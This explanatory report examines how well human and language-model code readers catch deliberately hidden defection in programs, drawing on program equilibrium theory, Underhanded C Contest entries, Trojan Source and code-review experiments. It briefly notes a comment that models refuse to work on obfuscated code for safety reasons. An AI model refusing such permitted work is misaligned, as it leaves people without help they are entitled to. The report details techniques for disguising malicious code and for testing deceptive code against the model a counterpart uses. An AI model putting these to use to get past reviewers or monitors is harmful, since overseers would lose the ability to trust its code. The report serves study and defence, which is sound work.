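# How reliably AI systems detect deliberately hidden defection when they read a program's code

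## What it means to trust a program by reading it

Anyone who has a program's source code, the text it is written in, can in principle work out what the program will do before it runs. Some researchers who study cooperation between AI agents want to use this by having each agent show the other the program that governs its actions, so that each can read the other's code before committing to anything. The weak point is the reading, because an agent that means to cheat has every reason to write code that looks honest. In this report, an *inspectable program* is one whose code another party can read before relying on it, and a *code reader* is the person or AI system that judges it. The code readers of most interest are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. How often they notice the cheating is an empirical question.

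### Two programs and one Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first tested in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect before learning the other's choice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets R = 3 (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P = 1 (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S = 0 (the sucker's payoff).

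| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, other 3 | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

Suppose two AI agents, working for different owners, play this game once by each submitting a program, and the programs are opaque, meaning that neither can read the other. Writing a program then gives the owners no advantage over simply picking a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out the argument for defecting. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side defects. Since defecting earns more either way, both programs defect and each owner gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

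The result can change once each program receives the other's text. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) built on the computing pioneer John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. An owner can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both owners submit this program, the texts match and each owner gets 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the other owner's program defects. The owner who switched then gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

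Game theorists call this setting an *open-source game*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by replacing only its own. Tennenholtz formalized the concept, though *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

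Reading each other's code makes it possible for programs to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because if one owner switches away from defection while the other doesn't, the payoff to the one who switches drops from 1 to 0.

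The exact-copy rule is also impractical because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If two honest owners write the same policy in slightly different words, their programs will defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that earlier researchers judged the test too fragile for practical use, and Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that any rewrite with the same behaviour defeats it. Theorists have responded with programs that cooperate after proving something about the opponent or simulating it. Another approach is to give the opponent's program to a language model and ask what the program will do. The model can handle paraphrase, but as Glass points out, this replaces proof with judgement, which is sometimes wrong.

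An exact-copy check accepts only programs identical to one's own, so an author can't hide anything in a program that passes. A reader that tolerates differences lets honest authors write in their own way, but it also gives dishonest authors room to hide defection.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a result for the extreme case, in which each player can always swap its program for another that makes whatever move the player likes and that the opponent cannot tell from the original. The stable outcomes in which neither side randomises its choice of program are then exactly those of the ordinary game without code reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that means mutual defection, because an owner who replaces a cooperative program with an indistinguishable one that defects collects 5 instead of 3 while the other program goes on cooperating. Real code readers fall somewhere between this case and perfect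 detection, and the theorem does not establish where.

### Hidden defection and what resembles it

*Hidden defection* is behaviour that betrays the other party and that the author has deliberately made hard to notice in the code. The "DefectBot" of Critch and colleagues does not qualify, because it defects against everyone openly. The author of hidden defection can be an AI system as well as a person. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some of their language-model agents to use deception where it helped, including through the presentation or logic of their code.

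In one example of hidden defection, a seller's program holds a buyer's deposit, which the seller promises to return if the buyer collects the goods by a deadline. The code compares the collection time with the deadline, and the comparison looks right. But the two times come from clocks in different time zones, so some buyers who arrive on time are counted as late and lose their deposits. The seller's programmer wrote it that way on purpose, which makes this hidden defection rather than a bug. More narrowly, it is *underhanded code*, which looks clear and innocent, misbehaves, and would pass for an honest mistake if someone found it. Programmers have competed at writing such code in the Underhanded C Contest.

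If the programmer had instead forgotten about time zones, the bug would be honest, but the program's text might be identical. The difference is what the programmer knew, which the code does not record. A reader deciding whether to hand over a deposit can ignore this difference, since the money is lost either way. It matters more to anyone who wants to punish cheats afterwards, because a cheat can claim the bug was an accident.

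*Obfuscated code* is code that someone has made visibly hard to understand, whether or not it does anything harmful. The seller might replace every meaningful name with random letters to keep competitors from copying the program, which might still return every deposit as promised. Unlike with underhanded code, the buyer can tell that they don't understand the program and can refuse to deal.

In the remaining case, the program is easy to understand but the explanation is false. Under the code, the seller keeps the deposit of anyone who arrives after noon, but the attached note promises a refund to everyone who arrives that day. A buyer who reads the code and ignores the note will catch the seller, but one who relies on the note to interpret the code may not.

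### Code review, pull requests and backdoors

Programmers were reading each other's code long before anyone proposed that AI agents do the same. Many people change a large program over the years, and most teams want a second person to look at a change before it takes effect, a practice called code review. The author usually submits the change as a *pull request*, which includes a description, and a reviewer approves or rejects it. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting service GitHub, lists the parts of a pull request: the description and comments, the exact lines changed, the results of automated tests, and a box for merging the change into the main program. The reviewer therefore sees both the code and the author's account of it, and that account can be wrong or dishonest.

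Language models now do much of this work. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, by March 2026 the company's AI reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. In August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, so one AI system can now review what another has produced. These figures show that the reviewer is widely used, but they do not measure how well it catches deceit. GitHub tests the reviewer against known problems in code, and in live use it tracks whether developers like the comments and whether they fix the flagged issues before merging. Both live measures depend on the reviewer's comments, so they cannot register a well-hidden flaw in the 29% of reviews where it makes none.

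Reviewers worry most about *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, whether they are accidental or deliberate. A *backdoor* is a hidden function that gives someone who knows its *trigger* either access or an effect that others do not expect. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the backdoor. For example, an office lock might open for staff badges and also for one long number that only the installer knows. A tester who tried a thousand badges would find nothing wrong.

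Backdoors are a large part of the case for reading a program's code rather than just running it and watching. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in a game where a player sees only how the other's program behaves on a set of test inputs, the other player can deviate undetectably on every input outside that set. The code has to contain the instruction that responds to the trigger, so a reader at least has a chance of finding it.

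### Why accuracy can mislead

Two numbers describe how well a code reader tells bad programs from harmless ones. The *detection rate* is the share of bad programs it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless programs it wrongly flags. If only one rate matters, a reader can easily perfect it, either by flagging every program to catch all the bad ones or by approving every program to avoid false alarms.

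Many reports instead give a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of all programs that the reader judged correctly. For example, three imaginary readers might each judge 1,000 programs, 10 of which contain a hidden defection.

| Reader | Bad programs caught (of 10) | Harmless programs flagged (of 990) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
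| Reads with some care | 8 | 99 | 80% | 10% | 89.9% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

If 99% of the programs are harmless, a reader can score 99% accuracy by calling every program harmless without reading any code, but it will never detect defection. Only a careful reader is useful, even if it scores 90%, because it can detect some of the programs that defect.

Even the careful reader, which catches 80% of bad programs, raises mostly false alarms. It flags 107 programs, of which 8 are bad, so about one alarm in thirteen is real, and somebody has to look into the others or turn away honest partners. If half of the 1,000 programs were bad, the same reader would flag 450, of which 400 would be bad. A laboratory result on an evenly split set of programs can therefore make a reader's alarms look far more reliable than they would be among mostly honest strangers.

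False alarms matter to agents that hope to cooperate, because mistaking a cooperator for a defector loses the deal. Glass calculates the losses for a game in which one side decides whether to split a sum or keep it all. With a stake of 60, a strategy loses about five times as much when it is misread by a partner who would otherwise have shared as when it shares needlessly itself. The ratio depends on that game's payoffs and would differ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a reader that protects its owner by suspecting everybody destroys the cooperation it was supposed to make possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use accuracy to measure how well language models read game strategies, which doesn't show whether the errors were defectors taken for cooperators or the reverse.

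### Accidents, lies and code designed to deceive

A detection rate also depends on where the bad programs came from, and researchers have tested code readers on flaws of very different origin.

Nobody makes accidental flaws hard to see on purpose, and many repeat errors that programmers have made and written about for decades. A reader that finds them has shown that it can follow code and knows the common ways code goes wrong. These abilities are necessary but far from sufficient for two agents to check each other.

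In other tests, the author lies about the flaw, either by calling the change a routine repair or by claiming in a comment that another part of the program already deals with the danger. The flaw itself may be ordinary, but a reader that would have understood the code without the lie can still miss it by believing the author. Testers can measure this effect by showing the same code with and without the lie and seeing how far the detection rate falls. Withholding the author's words from the reader is an obvious defence, but it also removes honest explanations, which are often useful.

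That defence does not help when the code itself was designed to deceive, because the reader cannot set the program aside. The author also picked the flaw because a reader seemed likely to miss it, and an author who knows what kind of reader to expect can pick better. A detection rate measured on accidental flaws will therefore probably overstate how often readers catch flaws chosen to get past them.

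Hidden defection in an open-source game is of this last kind, so tests with deliberately deceptive code give the most direct evidence about it. These tests are harder to set up than the others because someone must first write convincing deceptive programs. A real cheat could also send a false description with a deceptive program, so an experimenter who wants to know which one fooled the reader has to vary them separately.

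## The Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest was a competition in writing harmful programs that look harmless. Scott Craver, an electrical engineer at Binghamton University, founded it in 2005 and ran it until 2009, then again from 2013 to 2015. He took the idea from Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, whose entrants wrote vote-counting programs that miscounted. Craver's contest used C, a common programming language that gives programmers direct control of the computer's memory and does little to stop them misusing it.

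Each year Craver set an ordinary task and a way for the program to misbehave while doing it. The first contest, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) announced in *Underhanded C Contest*, asked for image-processing software that secretly put an identifying mark in the picture. In *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, Craver, posting as XcottCraver (2014), explained that short, readable programs earned more points because bugs are harder to hide in them. A bug also earned more if it would pass for an innocent error once found, and if it stayed inconspicuous in an editor that colours different parts of the code. A simple visual trick, such as a letter that looks like a digit, counted as much as one that needed deep technical knowledge. Entrants got extra points for spite, such as by putting the bad behaviour inside an error check.

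### Slips the eye passes over

In the 2009 contest, entrants wrote a program to sort through an airline's luggage-routing records. The hidden goal was to let an angry ticket agent misroute a passenger's bag by typing the right comment into a record.

Sam Blackburn won with a 99-line program that appears to clean up the agents' comments, using a list of swear words and their milder spellings. The list is missing one comma, which a reader can overlook by assuming that the list's regular pattern continues to the end. C joins two pieces of text that have no comma between them, so one of the swear words gets a replacement that is far too long. The excess text overwrites the field that marks the record for deletion, and the record disappears.

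A runner-up that year, under the name RHays, relied on a digit that was easy to mistake for the character that marks the end of a text. The surrounding code was clumsy and repetitive, which made the bug harder to see and gave the author an excuse. XcottCraver judged that the bug, if found, "looks like a sophomoric mistake rather than an intentional ...". So a reader who takes clumsy code as a sign of honesty can be wrong too.

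### Familiar operations with side effects

In 2008 the task was to write a program that blacked out a rectangle in an image so that someone could later recover part of what was underneath. John Meacham's winning program, 55 lines long, used an image format that stores the brightness of each point as a written number. It replaced every digit in the rectangle with a zero, which looks like the obvious way to black it out. But a bright point with a three-digit number became three zeros, while a dark point with a one-digit number became a single zero. The rectangle was perfectly black on screen, but anyone who opened the file as text could still tell bright points from dark ones. Someone reading the code correctly understands each step but wrongly assumes that a picture that looks blank contains no information.

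The 2014 task concerned a fictional social network under a government order to archive certain users' posts and keep the order secret. Entrants wrote the function that scanned each new post for a match, and their hidden goal was to let an informed outsider work out who was being watched. The function was supposed to read posts and user records without changing them, so the leak had to come from a change that nobody would notice. Deniability mattered more than usual because a programmer who leaked the order on purpose would be in serious trouble.

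The winning program had a routine that appeared only to check the time, but a bug in it overwrote the data passed to the scanner, and the change revealed the surveillance. Readers tend to assume that code which checks something doesn't change it. The 2007 winner had used a related trick, describing C's standard clock function incorrectly so that an ordinary request for the time altered neighbouring memory. Few reviewers would look up what such a familiar function does.

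### Arithmetic in a nuclear inspection

The last contest, in 2015, came closest to having two agents rely on the same program without trusting each other. In its scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and each wants proof that the other is dismantling real ones. An inspector could confirm this from a gamma-ray scan, but the scan would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The countries agree to use a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and reports only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that it generally worked correctly but gave a false "yes" under conditions that the country being inspected could arrange.

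The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, sponsored the contest and helped design the task. Its *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* linked the contest to real concerns about the technology used to monitor arms control. Craver delayed the results so that the organisation could examine the entries as actual inspectors would.

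About a third of the more than 40 entries used the same numerical trick, according to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016). When a calculation has no defined answer, such as zero divided by zero, the computer stores a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is above or below a threshold comes out false. An entrant could therefore make an unusual scan produce this value and write the last step so that "false" meant a match. The reader assumes that a scan that isn't below the threshold must have reached it.

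Most of these entries missed the shortlist. C programmers are wary of division without a check for zero, and the judges compared seeing it to "watching a toddler playing with a steak knife". Philipp Klenze did better by using a standard formula for comparing counts of random events that failed when a count was fairly large. A cheating country could realistically reach such a count with a suitable radioactive source.

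Other entrants put the trigger outside the scan. Two programs misbehaved if someone changed the number of processors available during the calculation, and Stephen Oman's did so if the computer's clock ran backwards during the measurement. Inspection experts told the judges that they could not rule out such tampering, because the host country might have physical custody of the machines. A reader predicting a program's behaviour therefore also needs to know who controls the computer it runs on.

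### Files that disagree

Larger programs are usually spread over several files, and two contest winners hid their bugs in a disagreement between files that each looked correct.

The 2013 task was to measure how many steps of friendship separate two users of a social network. The hidden goal was to make the attacker seem close to people who had never befriended them. Alex Olson's winning program was 54 lines long, in two files. It first checked whether a moderator had disabled either account, which looked like a sensible precaution. One file set aside space for the result of the check, but the other wrote a result twice that size. The excess overwrote the stored distance with the best possible value. This happened only for accounts whose names began with certain punctuation marks. Such an account got full access to everyone else's account, even if it had no friends.

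Linus Åkesson won in 2015 with a similar mismatch. He describes the entry as 66 lines in three files and warns that the documentation "may or may not be misleading". A reader would see the program check that the scan was not empty, smooth it, and compare its peaks with the reference by a textbook method. One file defined a number type as eight bytes long. Another used the standard mathematical library, which defines a type with the same name as four bytes long. No file contained both definitions, so a compiler (software that translates source code into a form the computer can run) would ordinarily find nothing wrong with either file.

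When the program ran, the comparison misread each number as two smaller ones. It used only half of the scan, and it compressed the values so much that 10 and 1,000 came out fairly close together. A country could remove most of the plutonium from a warhead, add some other source of radiation to pass the first check, and still get a "yes". The trick also depended on Åkesson's assumption that the scan would contain whole numbers no greater than about a million, which is reasonable for counts of radiation events.

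The judges liked that nothing else in the code would make a reader suspicious. However carefully a reviewer read each line, they could understand the method, approve each file and still miss the bug by assuming that a name meant the same thing throughout the program.

### When the screen shows different code

Gaëtan Leurent's program, a runner-up in 2013, exploited the compiler. It included an extra check that a number was within its permitted range. The number could go out of range only through an operation whose result C does not define, and compilers are allowed to assume that such operations never happen. An optimising compiler therefore removed the check as unnecessary, so the check appeared in the source code but not in the running program.

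In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described Trojan Source, an attack that changes how code appears to the reader. Unicode, the standard system for representing text on computers, includes invisible characters that control whether text runs left to right or right to left, so that English and Hebrew can share a line. When placed inside a comment or quoted text, these characters can make an editor display code in a different order from the one the compiler reads. For example, an instruction that ends a function early can look like part of a comment. The attack worked in C, Java, Python, JavaScript and several other languages.

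Toolmakers could respond quickly because software can search for the characters without understanding the program. Rust's developers made its compiler reject them by default and found no existing packages that used the attack. The C compiler GCC gained a warning, GitHub began to warn people viewing affected files, and the editor Visual Studio Code now makes the characters visible. A team that doesn't need right-to-left text can ban them. A language model that receives the raw text gets the hidden characters regardless of how the file is displayed, but it still has to recognise that they matter.

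### What simple checks would have caught

Rules of this kind also work against some of the older tricks. David A. Wheeler tried to find out how many in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. Wheeler asked for the complete set of Underhanded C entries but had not received it by the time of writing, so the counts come from 40 entries to Horn's 2004 vote-counting contest. Two of those entries were Wheeler's own.

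Five tricks account for 25 of the 40 programs. Nine programs misused C's macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands, and seven relied on confusing the letters l and O with the digits 1 and 0. Another five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for them. Two hid working code in what looked like a comment, and two swapped the symbol for comparing values with the one for assigning them. In 2003 an attacker tried to slip a one-character change of this last kind into the Linux operating system. Nicholas Weaver wrote in a comment under Schneier's post that people caught it only because the change had bypassed the normal approval process.

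Wheeler then chose five countermeasures: a tool that watches for memory errors while the program runs, strict limits on abbreviations, a ban on the easily confused letters in names, editing tools that expose code hidden in comments, and a large set of compiler warnings.

| Outcome | Entries (of 40) |
|---|---|
| At least one countermeasure exposes the trick | 30 |
| A compiler warning should have exposed it but failed because of an apparent fault | 1 |
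| No countermeasure exposes it, but the code looks suspicious | 6 |
| No countermeasure exposes it and the code does not look suspicious | 3 |

That 75% is encouraging, but it is not the detection rate to expect against a new opponent. Wheeler picked the countermeasures after studying the entries, and acknowledged that someone might call this unfair. He also did not run the memory tool on every program, so its results are predictions. The entrants had no reason to defeat these particular checks, but a dishonest author who expects them can run the same tools and revise the program until it passes. Wheeler therefore suggests keeping the details of some countermeasures secret.

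The study did not test the countermeasures on harmless programs, so it has no false alarm rate. Wheeler cites earlier work by Les Hatton, who applied a well-known set of safety rules for C to real code and found far too many false alarms for each real problem.

Checks for common mistakes also do little to catch errors in a program's underlying idea. Many winners of a separate contest for underhanded cryptography used specialised weaknesses in the mathematics, and Wheeler concluded that only specialists could review such code properly. A 2017 contest showed that the problem extends to another language, Solidity, which is used to write "smart contracts", programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Many entrants gave their own variables the names of built-in features, so familiar words no longer had their usual meaning. Solidity's developers used the entries to improve the language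 and its warnings.

### How much the contest proves

The contest shows that a program of 50 to 100 readable lines can hide deliberate misbehaviour well enough to impress experienced programmers. It doesn't measure how often such programs get past a reader. The 2008 contest drew more than 100 entries, and the public write-up describes only the best three in detail. In that year and later ones, judges dismissed other entries as contrived or too easy to spot. Anyone who looks only at the winners will overestimate how well the average attempt works.

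Unlike ordinary readers, the judges also knew that every program was malicious and what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which Craver had specified. In 2015 they read each program before opening the author's explanation. But they never mixed in honest programs or reported how many bugs they had found unaided, so the contest provides neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for human reviewers. A commenter on Schneier's 2005 post had proposed something closer to a proper test, in which students would get five programs and be told only that at least one was malicious.

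Even with their advantage, the judges sometimes struggled. XcottCraver wrote that working out what the 2008 entries did "wasn't easy" and admitted to still being confused by one of the 2013 runners-up. Wheeler found that Horn's published explanations were wrong, misleading or missing the relevant code for four of the vote-counting programs. The published version of one of those four contained no attack, so Wheeler excluded it, leaving the 40 in the study. If people who know that a program is malicious can misidentify the reason, a reader who assumes it is harmless will probably do worse. Practice may help, since Wheeler found the tricks easier to spot after reading a number of them, but Wheeler also noted that the entries were sorted from hardest to easiest.

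The contest may also understate the danger. Entrants competed for a gift certificate worth $100 or $200, or for $1,000 in 2015. Someone who stood to gain a large sum from a hidden defection would have reason to work much harder.

### Language models and obfuscated code

Judges of a different competition, the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC), have tested whether language models can analyse its entries. Entrants make their code as hard to understand as they can, usually for fun. The judges ran these tests during the four-year break before IOCCC's *Twenty Eighth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* (2025) announced its winners.

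In The New Stack's *The ‘Obfuscated C Code Contest’ Confronts the Age of AI* (2025), Leonid Broukhis, a judge since 1998, said that the models could guess the purpose of some entries from their overall structure or use of mathematics, but were "completely clueless" about others. The judges gave no success rate and did not use the models to pick winners.

Those remarks are from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. When the next winners appeared in June 2026, an entrant wrote on Hacker News that models were "pretty good at deobfuscating many entries", including the entrant's own. Another commenter complained that leading models often refuse to work on such code for safety reasons and aren't very good at it anyway. These anecdotes don't settle how well current models do.

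Success on obfuscated code would still leave open how reliably models detect deliberately hidden defection. In the mailing-list discussion *Trojan Source Attacks*, Wheeler described underhanded code as "easy to understand WRONGLY". A model that can't follow an obfuscated program may show that it is confused, but it can give a clear, confident and false explanation of an underhanded program.

Language models might well catch some tricks that fooled the contest's judges, since a missing comma or a digit that resembles a letter exploits the weaknesses of human eyes. But it would be hard to test this on the famous entries, because the winning programs have been online for years next to full explanations of their bugs, and a model that gives the right answer may simply remember it. New programs would avoid that problem, but programmers could tailor them to fool a model instead of a person. Landon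 Curt Noll, the founder of the obfuscated contest, has suggested that future entrants use language models to check whether their code is hard to understand. Someone writing underhanded code could likewise test it on the model that the other party is likely to use, and submit only a program that passes.

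## What human reviewers miss

The judges of the Underhanded C Contest knew that every program they read was malicious, but people who review code at work rarely have reason to suspect this. Several research teams have measured what developers notice under more ordinary conditions, usually by planting flaws in a program and asking people to review it. The results give only a rough human baseline for AI code readers, because most of the planted flaws imitate accidental mistakes and few of the experiments include harmless code.

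### Thirty hired reviewers

In one study from the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security problems by hand. The application, which managed a website's content, had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None of the reviewers found all seven. Their overall effectiveness was low and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted how well a reviewer did.

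The 2013 study is also one of the few to look at false alarms. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Some of the reviewers who seemed better may therefore just have been more willing to report a suspected vulnerability.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Besides security, most reviewers have to check things like whether a change works and whether the next programmer will understand it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recreated this situation in a 2021 online experiment with 146 people, most of them software developers. The researchers told participants only that the study was meant to improve code review.

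Each participant read about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations that failed to check some user input. For 80 participants, the mistake allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which text that a user types into a form becomes part of a database command. The other 66 read a version that let employees buy extra vacation days but didn't reject negative numbers. If an employee entered one, the program would credit them with money instead of charging them.

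Of the 80 people shown the SQL injection, 52 noticed it, but only 14 of the 66 shown the problem with negative numbers noticed it. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the other flaw did. The remaining 60 participants never found the flaw in their version.

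Checking the input would fix both flaws, so the difference probably comes from familiarity. Textbooks teach SQL injection, and one participant called it a "school example". The vacation code doesn't look like a known attack, so to see the problem, a reviewer has to wonder who would gain from entering a strange number. Hidden defection in an agent's program is more likely to resemble the vacation flaw, since a dishonest author would avoid patterns that reviewers know well.

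In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) then tested whether an instruction at the start would help. They gave 150 people 160 lines of website registration code with two flaws. The code wrote private account data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group heard nothing about security, and another learned that the researchers were interested in security problems.

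| Flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative number of vacation days (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Private data in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The 2021 rows show results for the same participants on both looks at the code, while the 2022 rows show results for separate groups. In 2021, participants learned that a vulnerability existed, which someone reading a stranger's program can't know beforehand. The 2022 instruction only told participants where to focus, so any organisation could give it to its reviewers.

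In the study by Braz and colleagues, a sentence or two of instructions had a large effect, raising the detection rate about four and a half times, from 12% to 54%. These rates cover both flaws, and the 54% includes everyone who received the instruction, with or without a checklist. The study reports that instructed participants were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds rather than detection rates.

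The checklists made no measurable difference. One had 22 questions and the other had only seven, all relevant to the code, and both covered the two flaws. But they could not make up for missing knowledge, and one participant who saw the question about password protection still judged MD5 "a good choice". Language models are unlikely to share this weakness, because people have been writing about the problems with MD5 for years.

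Other evidence also suggests that reviewers often know more about security than they use. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from PHP and OpenSSL, two large open-source projects, and found that reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 kinds of coding weakness. Reviewers can evidently recognise most kinds of problem, but only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, concerned possible security flaws, according to earlier research that Braz and colleagues cite.

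Neither experiment measured a false alarm rate, because every participant received flawed code. The researchers counted a flaw as found only if the reviewer's comments identified it, so vague suspicion would not have raised the scores. But the instruction may also have led people to object to harmless code. In 2021, eight of the participants who missed the vacation flaw even after the warning mistook an ordinary bug elsewhere in the code for the vulnerability. That mistake might do no harm if the reviewer only has to accept or refuse the program, but a reviewer who fixes the bug and then trusts the program would leave the vulnerability in place.

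### Experience, time and size

Years of professional experience made no clear difference in either of these experiments, which agrees with the results from the 30 hired reviewers. Habits seemed to matter more. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code often, or who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code, were more likely to find the flaw. In the 2022 experiment, people who said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code were again more likely to succeed, but only for the error log.

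Reviewers who spent longer also found the error-log flaw more often, and those who were interrupted missed it more often. Neither time nor interruptions had a clear effect on whether reviewers found the password flaw. This may be because a reviewer who knows about MD5 only needs to see the name, while finding the error-log flaw requires working out what information ends up in a message. However, the researchers did not set the time limits, so more interested reviewers may have both stayed longer and read better.

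The experiments used short programs, and Braz and colleagues caution that larger changes are harder to review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. In that study, 29 developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines that the researchers had planted with ordinary quality problems, such as duplicated code and logic errors. Reviewers did worst on the two longest programs. On one of these, the odds of noticing a given problem were about an eighth of those on a small maze-drawing program. The difference for the other was not statistically clear, and the programs differed in more than length.

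Even several hundred lines is little compared with a real project, where a reviewer first has to find the right file. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 practitioners looked for a backdoor in files that the researchers had already selected. This tests whether people recognise a backdoor when they are looking at it. They could be much less likely to find it in a whole project.

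### Code disguised on purpose

Few experiments with human readers combine deliberate disguise with harmless examples. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) describes one with an unusual task. The paper studies attacks on AI systems that search for code, in which an attacker plants a trigger in code samples to make the system recommend them. The researchers explained backdoors to the participants, showed them 100 samples, 25 of them with a trigger, and asked which ones someone had tampered with. The majority verdict of three people decided each case.

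The researchers scored the verdicts with a measure called F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged samples that really are bad:

F1 = 2 × (detection rate × share of flags that are correct) / (detection rate + share of flags that are correct)

Participants had F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect, on an older and more obvious kind of trigger. On the disguised kind, they scored between 0.35 and 0.46, about the same as someone who flagged all 100 samples without reading them. Flagging everything would catch every trigger, but only about 25% of the flags would be right, which gives an F1 of 0.40. These triggers were planted to mislead a search system and did not make the program itself cheat, so the scores may not carry over to hidden defection.

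Another test used malicious code suggested by an AI coding assistant that researchers had tampered with. Nine of the ten participants in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) accepted at least one of the assistant's two malicious suggestions. The tenth made small changes to the suggested code because it didn't work well enough, but the malicious part remained. Several participants had security experience. However, the participants were trying to finish a programming task, and someone who was only reviewing the code might have been more careful.

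### Reviewing with an AI's help

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues mainly tested what happens when a reviewer starts from an AI system's comments. In each of the 72 reviews, the reviewer worked with no help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem. Participants believed that an AI system had written the researchers' review.

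Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems without help. The median was the same with GPT-4's review, although that review already pointed out 42% of the problems on average. Having the review didn't save them time or make them more confident. They reported more problems in total with it, but the additional ones were mostly minor. When the review they started from listed every planted problem, they usually kept everything in it and so reported 100%.

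The assisted reviewers stayed close to the places the AI system had mentioned. Unassisted reviewers together commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. If the AI system misses something that a dishonest author has hidden, a reviewer who starts from its comments may be less likely to look in the right place. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own.

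GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the 42% is weak evidence about current AI reviewers. But human reviewers could still tend to follow the AI's lead, which would matter most for whatever a better model still overlooks. Later work has not settled whether they do. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment in which ten developers reviewed code with an AI assistant, but it aimed to study their experience with the tool.

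Software engineers who use AI assistants now tend to think about security when they check code, rather than while writing it as they once did, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which is based on interviews and observed work sessions with 15 engineers. This could be risky. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without GitHub's Copilot after learning that the researchers would assess security. None produced a fully secure program, and many did not realise that their final version was insecure. Telling people to think about security evidently doesn't always have the effect it had on Braz and colleagues' reviewers.

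### What reviewers make of the author

Reviewers usually know who wrote a change, and this can affect their verdict even when the code stays the same. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one repair and an AI system the other, although AI systems had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but those who switched tended to choose the repair labelled as human, and some admitted to the bias. The experiment measured preference between two repairs, so it does not show whether trust in an author makes people overlook a flaw.

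Labels can also change how people read code without changing what they look at. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers read human-written code with a comment that attributed parts of it to a fictional AI tool. The reviewers took more time but applied the same scrutiny.

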